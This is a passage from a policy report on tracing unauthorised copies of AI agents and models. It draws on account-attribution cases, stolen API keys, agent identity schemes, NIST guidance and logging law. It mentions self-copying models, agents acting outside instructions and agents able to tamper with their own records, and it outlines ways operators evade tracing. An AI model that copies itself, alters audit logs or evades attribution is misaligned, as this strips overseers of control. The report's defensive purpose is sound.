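Copies that run on their own weights, such as the copies of Qwen in Palisade's experiment, can't be traced this way because they send nothing to a vendor. Agents made of text files can be traced if they call a hosted model, and so can agents using an open-weight model that a commercial service runs for them. Chocron and colleagues argue that even malicious operators have good reason to use hosted models, because these are the most capable and need no hardware. That is plausible for a fraudster, but someone who wants copies to survive a vendor's suspension has an equally good reason to avoid hosted models.

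### Grouping accounts by operator

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission to train their own. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These accounts weren't copies of an AI system in the sense used here, and distillation doesn't transfer a model's weights. But Anthropic had to show that thousands of accounts belonged to a few operators, and an investigator of AI copies would have to do the same.

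This takes evidence that groups the accounts and evidence that identifies who operates them. In the DeepSeek case, the accounts could be grouped because they shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and coordinated their timing. To identify the operators, Anthropic says it traced request metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it relied on metadata and infrastructure, and checked the timing against the company's published product plans. Anthropic also used network addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

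| Company | Exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it | Evidence for a single operator |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payments, synchronised traffic, metadata leading to researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Metadata matching senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata, infrastructure, timing of product plans |

When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. This is good evidence that somebody was coordinating the accounts, but it does little to show who, because anyone collecting Claude's answers would want the newest model's.

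Grouping accounts by shared details can easily link unrelated ones. Among 24,000 accounts there are about 288 million possible pairs. If two unrelated accounts had a one-in-a-million chance of sharing some detail, about 288 pairs would share it by chance, and each of those pairs could merge two unrelated groups. An investigator should therefore look for accounts that share several rare details.

Resellers make it harder to trace accounts to one operator. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so the companies allegedly bought access through proxy services that open accounts in bulk. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. An investigator could use a shared payment card to identify the reseller, but would need the content or metadata of the requests to tell its customers apart.

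Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says that Alibaba used two main pools of accounts, and that some of these accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and accuses seven Chinese companies in all.

Counting accounts is therefore a poor way to count operators. A separate Anthropic analysis covers 832 accounts linked to malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Far fewer than 832 people may have used them, or more than 832 if some accounts belonged to resellers.

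An operator can also spread requests so thinly that no single account stands out. According to the September report, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts. That is an average of fewer than six requests per account per day.

Banning accounts one at a time does little against an operator who can open more. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Anthropic says it now tries to attribute such accounts to an organisation so it can act against all of them together. The same reasoning supports tracing AI copies back to their source instead of deleting them as they appear.

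Identifying the operator didn't stop the activity either. Anthropic named DeepSeek in February as the source of about 150,000 exchanges, then attributed 12.1 million to it in just 14 days of July. Moonshot's figure rose from 3.4 million to 23 million. The periods aren't comparable, and better detection could explain part of the increase, but both companies evidently still had access. Anthropic could close their accounts but not the proxy services that supplied them.

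### What outsiders could verify

None of the three companies named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published its report on the accusations. PC Gamer reports that the Chinese embassy called a similar White House claim in April "pure slander".

Anthropic's February post contains no list of accounts, network addresses or payment records, and doesn't explain what the "request metadata" was. It also gives no dates for the MiniMax campaign that readers could compare with MiniMax's public plans. Outsiders therefore can't check the link between any account and any company. Examining the companies' models wouldn't settle it, since a distilled model appears unrelated to the original when their weights are compared. Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion, because it already supported restricting chip exports to China and the post argues that distillation strengthens the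 case for doing so.

Others have made similar accusations. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies, including all three from Anthropic's February post. The advisory lists which American models each company targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

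The advisory makes the general accusation more credible, but it isn't clear how independent it is of Anthropic. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities, so the agencies may have relied partly on its evidence. The figure of 24,000 accounts comes from Anthropic, and no public source confirms it.

### When the account belongs to someone else

Even a correct match between an agent and an account can lead to the wrong person. The September report says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers. If one of those customers had been running a harmful agent, a marker would have appeared in Anthropic's logs under a fraudulent account that the customer had never heard of. To find the customer, investigators would have needed the logs of the company that forwarded the request.

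The account may also belong to another victim. Software normally uses a hosted model by sending an API key, a string of characters that identifies the account to charge. Anyone who has the key can use the model at the owner's expense, and the vendor's logs will list that use under the owner's account.

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. Anthropic says the hacktivist ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, which they found by searching public software packages for keys that developers had left in them. They rotated the keys, so their requests were mixed in with the real owners' requests. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and says the attacker got into at least 14. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* also describes the campaign,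 but its information comes from Anthropic's report.

If one of the parties had used a marker to trace the attacking agent, the vendor would have found the session and then the account of a company that had carelessly published its key. Suspending that account would have cut off a second victim and left the attacker with the other keys.

The vendor then has to trace the stolen key to whoever was using it. It can separate the owner's requests from the thief's by comparing network addresses, working hours and the content of the requests. If the thief's address also appears in other customers' accounts, those customers have probably had their keys stolen too, and the vendor can warn them, including any who haven't noticed anything wrong.

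The address may belong to another compromised machine, as the address of Witty's Patient Zero could have. Knowing where the key leaked may not help much either, since anyone could have downloaded a public software package, and whoever took the key may have sold it. Anthropic describes a market in which thieves sell keys to brokers, who supply resellers, who sell access to people who may not know it is stolen.

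In another of the report's cases, a Russian-speaking criminal broke into a testing system at a company that sells AI services and stole its API keys for several vendors' models. The criminal's software then switched automatically from his or her own keys to the stolen ones, and used them to keep attacking that company and to attack others. A trace from one of the later targets would have ended at the first company's account.

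But the break-in at the company came before the switch, when the attacker was still using their own keys. The sessions behind the break-in would lead to the attacker's own account, perhaps under a false name but with a payment method and a login history. An investigator who reaches a stolen key should therefore find out how its owner lost it and trace that attack as well.

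## The records that tracing would need

An investigator can trace a cluster back only as far as somebody kept records. The next table compares the records in the seven cases described so far.

| Case | What linked child to parent | Who held the record | How long the trace took | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Patients' accounts of whom they had met and where | Patients and health services | About one working day per patient in Rotterdam | Sources without symptoms, and strangers |
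| Two computer worms | Numbers in Witty's packets; publication times of Shai-Hulud's packages | Network telescopes; the npm registry | Results came the next year for Witty, within days for Shai-Hulud | Who was behind the first machine or account |
| The instruction in *Share-Borne AI Virus* | Which documents each assistant had read | The researchers | Not reported | In the worst run, a path to the source for 42% of infected assistants |
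| Palisade's self-copying models | Logins and file transfers | Three hosting companies | Nobody needed to trace them | Any test of whether the hosts kept logs |
| Miqu | Similar weights, perhaps a watermark | Mistral, and anyone with the files | A few days | How the file left the customer |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Credentials, a storage account and a server name that both companies found | OpenAI and Hugging Face | 9 days from the break-in | Exact times of the agents' actions |
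| Fraudulent Claude accounts | Payment methods and request metadata | Anthropic | Not published | The customers behind the resellers |

Some COVID-19 patients could name the person who had infected them. In the software cases, nobody had a record of the parent except in Palisade's experiment, where the researchers had set up the chain themselves. In the other cases, investigators had to infer the connection from timing, matching credentials or similar weights. Tracing would be much easier if somebody recorded each copy's parent when the copy started.

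### A minimum record for each new copy

Each record would need the copy's identifier, its parent's identifier, a hash of the weights, the host, the paying account and the time.

The identifier is a string unique to each copy, so that different companies' records can refer to the same copy. An investigator can trace a copy back one step through its parent's identifier, and find its siblings by searching for other records with the same parent. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Identical files always give the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a different one, so comparing hashes shows whether two copies run exactly the same weights. An investigator has to go to the host to stop the copy, and can start with the paying account to find out who is responsible. The time is needed to put identical copies in order, because comparing their weights can't show which came first.

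In the invented example of five rented machines, the records for D and E would have listed A as their parent. The records for A, B and C would have listed the storage folder, so the parent field has to accept a file as well as a running copy.

If a vendor hosts the model, the vendor's name for the model version can replace the hash. An agent made of text files also needs a hash of those files, because thousands of unrelated agents may use the same model. Somebody has to compute that hash when the agent is copied, before either agent changes its memories. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes a similar scheme, in which each agent has a short-lived identity bound to a signature of its current code and model.

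Much of this information already exists, in pieces. The next table shows what each kind of company would normally have, though practice varies.

| Item | Model vendor | Cloud provider | Software registry | Agent operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy's identifier | Session number | Machine number | Upload or version number | Sometimes |
| Parent's identifier | No | No | Only if the uploader states it | Sometimes, for sub-agents |
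| Hash of the weights | Knows the model version | No | Yes, for files it stores | Rarely |
| Host | Caller's network address | Yes | Downloader's address, if logged | Yes |
| Paying account | Yes | Yes | Uploader's account, but downloads may be anonymous | Its own accounts |
| Time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |

Nobody keeps a verified record of the parent. No identifier carries over from one column to the next either, so the cloud provider whose machine made the call cannot interpret a vendor's session number. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes this as the difference between a local identifier, which works inside one organisation's systems, and a global one, which works anywhere on the internet. It recommends being able to map one to the other.

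An operator's own logs can also be useless for tracing. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, points out that when an agent logs in with a person's credentials, every log records the agent's actions as that person's. Its members report that private equity firms have deployed assistants that access email and document systems this way.

Records also expire. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) lists the published default retention period for OpenAI's API as 30 days, with no retention for customers on zero-data-retention terms. US federal agencies must keep their security logs searchable for at least six months and retrievable for at least a year, according to FedScoop's *Shared cyber services turn recent OMB memo into cyber advantage*.

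Thirty days is short compared with how long these incidents take to become public. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes 59 incidents, compiled by the company Manifold Security, in which agents did harm that their operators had not intended. The median time from the agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days. After a delay that long, a victim who learned of the incident from the disclosure and asked a vendor to search its logs would be 40 days too late, unless the vendor had already set the relevant logs aside. Only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version, which makes it harder for others to check whether they had encountered the same agent.

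### Identifiers for agents

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested attaching identifiers to some of an agent's outputs, such as purchases, so that people could link an action to the agent and to its user, developer and deployer (the organisation that runs the model for users, which this report mostly calls a vendor). *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) worked out a fuller scheme that includes links between parents and children.

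In their scheme each instance has an identifier in two parts, one shared by every instance of the same system and one unique to that instance. Attached to it are facts about the instance, such as past incidents, the instances it has created and the instance that created it. They illustrate its use with an invented case of telephone fraud:

1. A user has an agent start several sub-agents, perhaps with different vendors, and each one makes scam calls.
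2. The telephone service asks every sub-agent for its ID and stores it with the record of the call.
3. Some victims complain, and the police obtain the call records and, if necessary, a warrant for the vendors' logs.
4. The sub-agents' IDs lead to the agent that created them, and from there to the user.

Chan and colleagues end the example there. Since the first agent's ID would also list its descendants, the police could then find sub-agents whose victims hadn't complained.

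They claim only that the IDs might save time, because the police could also trace the calls through network addresses with help from internet providers. That is probably right for a fraud that happened last week, but it's less convincing for a chain of eight copies, where the police would have to make a new request to an internet provider at every step.

Vendors would need rules about when a link exists. Chan and colleagues suggest that a saved session should keep its ID when the user reopens it. If a user branches a conversation into two, each branch should get a new ID that points back to the original. A fine-tuned model should get a new system identifier that points to the model it came from.

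A user can avoid all these links by pasting the text of an old session into a new one. The vendor could look for this by comparing the inputs of the user's sessions, but Chan and colleagues consider such comparison invasive and perhaps suitable only where the stakes are high. Unfortunately, an agent made of text files is copied in much the same way, and the copy may be under a different account.

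*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that once a trace is finished, a vendor could use an ID to stop only the harmful agent. Administrators can already stop a single running program this way, using the number the operating system gives it. Otherwise, the vendor may have to suspend a whole account, including unrelated sessions.

Tracing also requires a record that links each ID to somebody. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the available technology, reports that standards groups mostly treat agents like other server software and issue them cryptographic credentials. It cites an industry group that also wants an authoritative registry that lists an owner of record for every identity.

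### Standards work in 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on agent identity in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper asked companies what an agent's identity should contain, whether it should be temporary, and how to log agents' actions so that nobody can tamper with the records. The project covers agents that organisations run on their own systems, but at first leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, which would include most unauthorised copies.

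Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that NIST received around 650 responses and decided to look at consumers' agents too. These may be harder to identify. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, NIST warned in August that an agent running locally under its user's account is difficult to track in any central register.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October with ten principles. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and a tamper-evident record of its actions that it can't alter. If one agent launches another, making the new agent traceable to its launcher amounts to recording its parent. NIST acknowledges that current standards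 and technology don't fully meet every principle.

Eleven days earlier, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA had published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which gives advice on AI agents that act outside their instructions. It lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, which US agencies now call "super intelligence". One practice is to map and restrict the ways an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored.

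The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* recommends several measures that would help with a trace. It says organisations should keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent did, and preserve the weights and environment as evidence. They should also check whether similar agents were involved, which is close to a search for siblings. If an agent broke into another party's systems, the organisation should notify that party and share timelines and transcripts with it, even if it wasn't the final target.

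The practices apply to what the agencies call control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. A thief stealing weights or a criminal ordering an agent to copy itself is not a control incident, although it may well be a cybersecurity incident under other guidance. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the advice leaves victims dangerously exposed.

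More detailed guidance on evidence doesn't exist yet. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to examine how its log-management guidance should cover model lifecycle events, provenance and forensic evidence. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also lists dividing responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. Until those responsibilities are settled, each party can reasonably assume that another is responsible for keeping the parent's identifier.

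### When links are missing

Even a good system will lose some records. If each copy's record survives independently with probability q, a chain of eight links is complete with probability q⁸, which is 43% when q is 0.9 and 92% when q is 0.99.

An incomplete chain still has some value, because it can take an investigator part of the way to the source and each step can reveal sibling copies. If each of the eight links is recorded with independent probability q, an investigator working back from the last copy traces an average of q + q² + … + q⁸ links before meeting a gap or reaching the source. This average is 5.1 links when q is 0.9 and 7.6 when q is 0.99.

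Recording the parent's identifier also makes gaps visible. In the earlier worm log, a missing connection made B look like the origin. If A's record is missing but B's record lists A as its parent, the investigator still knows to trace back another step. The investigator can also tell that two copies are siblings if their records list the same parent, even when that parent's record is lost.

If each record also named the grandparent, an investigator could skip a single missing record. The trace would then fail only if the detected copy's own record was missing or two records in a row were. At q = 0.9, the chance of tracing eight links back to the source would rise from 43% to 85%.

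A cluster gives an investigator several chances. With five detected copies, each with a 30% chance of leading to the shared source, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

One trail may be misleading, and a careful investigator would like two that agree. That happens 47% of the time.

These calculations assume that the gaps are independent, but often they won't be. If all five copies ran at one hosting company, an investigator can trace either all of them or none, depending on whether the company kept its logs. If there is a 30% chance that it did, the chance of finding the source is also 30%, the same as with one copy. Copies found at five different companies are more useful to an investigator than five found at one.

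Trails to the same source may also share their earliest links. If five trails of eight links shared no links, at least one would be complete 94% of the time at q = 0.9. If all five share the four links nearest the source, this falls to 65%, because a gap in any of those four breaks every trail.

The records of the links nearest the source are the oldest, so they expire first. At 150 hours per generation, the slowest estimate for TV boxes, eight generations take 50 days. If every host deletes its logs after 30 days, the records of the first three links will already be gone when an investigator catches the eighth copy as it starts. Palisade's models would have made eight hops in about seven hours, so the logs would still hold the whole chain if the copies were detected promptly.

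### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest logging duty. Systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, must be able to record events automatically. Their providers and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

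If someone hijacked a recruitment agent and had it start copies elsewhere, six months of logs could show when that happened. But the logging duty does not cover a general-purpose agent merely because it could be misused, and it does not require anyone to record a copy's parent. Someone running a stolen copy is also unlikely to comply with it.

The Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay. The Act's voluntary code of practice gives providers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases where someone steals a model's weights or the model sends them out itself. Such a report would give investigators an early warning that a source exists, but it wouldn't identify who has the copies.

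California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered its weights were spreading would therefore have no duty to report it under that heading until somebody had been hurt, which may be months after the leak.

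New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, has a shorter limit of 72 hours. In all three places, the limit runs only from when the developer knows about the incident. If deadlines like these had covered the Medicare portal case, they could have shortened the ten or more days that OpenAI waited before telling the Australian government, but not the weeks before OpenAI found out. The reports also go to governments, and the victim's logs may be expiring in the meantime.

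The United States has considered making cloud providers check who their customers are, which would make the paying account in the minimum record more reliable. Arnold & Porter (2024) explain that President Trump ordered such rules for foreign customers in January 2021 and President Biden extended them to foreign resellers in October 2023. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists the rule as not yet enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

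The proposal defines cloud services broadly enough to include proxy services, which people often use to hide where traffic comes from (Slack, Duffy and colleagues, *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*). That could help with cases like the fraudulent Claude accounts, where the trail ran through resellers and proxies. But the rule would cover only American providers and check only their foreign customers. In Palisade's chain, that leaves out the machines rented from the Canadian provider and any machine that an American had rented. The rule also wouldn't reveal that somebody was using a customer's stolen password.

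### Objections to keeping the record

Investigators would need records of who runs each agent, on which machine and since when, but these records would also interest advertisers, thieves and governments. Chan and colleagues warn that timestamps and details of an agent's activity could help outsiders identify its user. Attackers might steal the database that connects IDs to accounts, or a government might force a vendor to open it. Businesses could also track a long-running agent by its ID, much as websites track people with cookies.

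The minimum record contains no conversations, so it is less intrusive than some alternatives. The marker protocol that Chocron and colleagues propose, for example, needs the text of sessions. The minimum record also doesn't need a central database. Each company could keep its own records and pass on only the identifier needed for the next step, as in the method for tracing worms across several networks. The vendor could store the link to a named person separately and disclose it only to authorities with a legal right to it.

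The remaining data is still sensitive. It could reveal, for example, that a newspaper started forty agents the night before a big story. This is a good reason to delete the records after a fixed period, but a shorter period also means more lost links. The National Law Review advises companies to reconcile evidence preservation with their privacy and data-minimisation duties before an incident.

Storage wouldn't cost much. Each record would take 104 bytes: two 16-byte identifiers, a 32-byte hash, 16 bytes each for the host and the account, and 8 for the time. Records for a billion new copies would take 104 GB, less than one set of the Qwen weights that Palisade's agents installed. Most of the spending would be on changing software so that the parent's identifier reaches whoever keeps the record, and on staff to answer investigators' questions.

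Forged records are a more serious problem, because they can incriminate the wrong person. Chan and colleagues describe three attacks: altering an ID on its way to the recipient, inventing an ID and attributing it to a trusted vendor, and attaching someone else's genuine ID to one's own agent. Encrypted connections and digital signatures deal with the first two fairly well. Preventing the third requires a reliable link between the ID and what the agent sends, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that people could steal IDs. Chan and colleagues conclude that an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation. A login or payment record from another company would be a useful check, since a forger would have to alter that too.

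Agents may also tamper with records. OpenAI's agents had the access to do so in July 2026. Darinor recommends keeping the audit trail in storage that the agent can't rewrite. The parent copy shouldn't hold the only record of its child. If the child's host records the time and the sender too, deleting the parent's log won't remove the link between the two copies.

The hardest copies to trace are unregistered ones, such as a copy someone runs on their own computer from downloaded weights. Chan and colleagues suggest that services could ask for an ID before letting an agent make a large payment or use a telephone line, and that an automated issuer could provide IDs to people who run their own models. Under their proposal, agents without an ID could still use services, perhaps at a slower rate.

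A missing ID will remain weak evidence, because ordinary software has no such IDs and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* expresses doubt that extending them to all programs is feasible. But when an unregistered copy runs on a rented machine, the cloud provider still has a record of the host, the account and the time, whether or not the copy cooperates. A copy on privately owned hardware leaves no such record unless it contacts somebody else's system, and an investigator then has only that system's records.

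A hash can show that a copy runs an open-weight model such as Qwen, but millions of people may lawfully have the same file, so the hash does little to narrow the search. The parent's identifier and the host matter more. Fine-tuning the weights also changes the hash, so investigators then have to compare weights or look for a mark the developer put in them.

Even complete records can be hard to obtain across borders. The three hosting companies in Palisade's chain may be subject to different privacy and retention laws. If each had an 80% chance of answering an investigator before its logs expired, all three would do so about half the time. Companies could improve those odds by agreeing to preserve relevant logs as soon as another company asks, and to decide afterwards whether the law allows them to hand the logs over.
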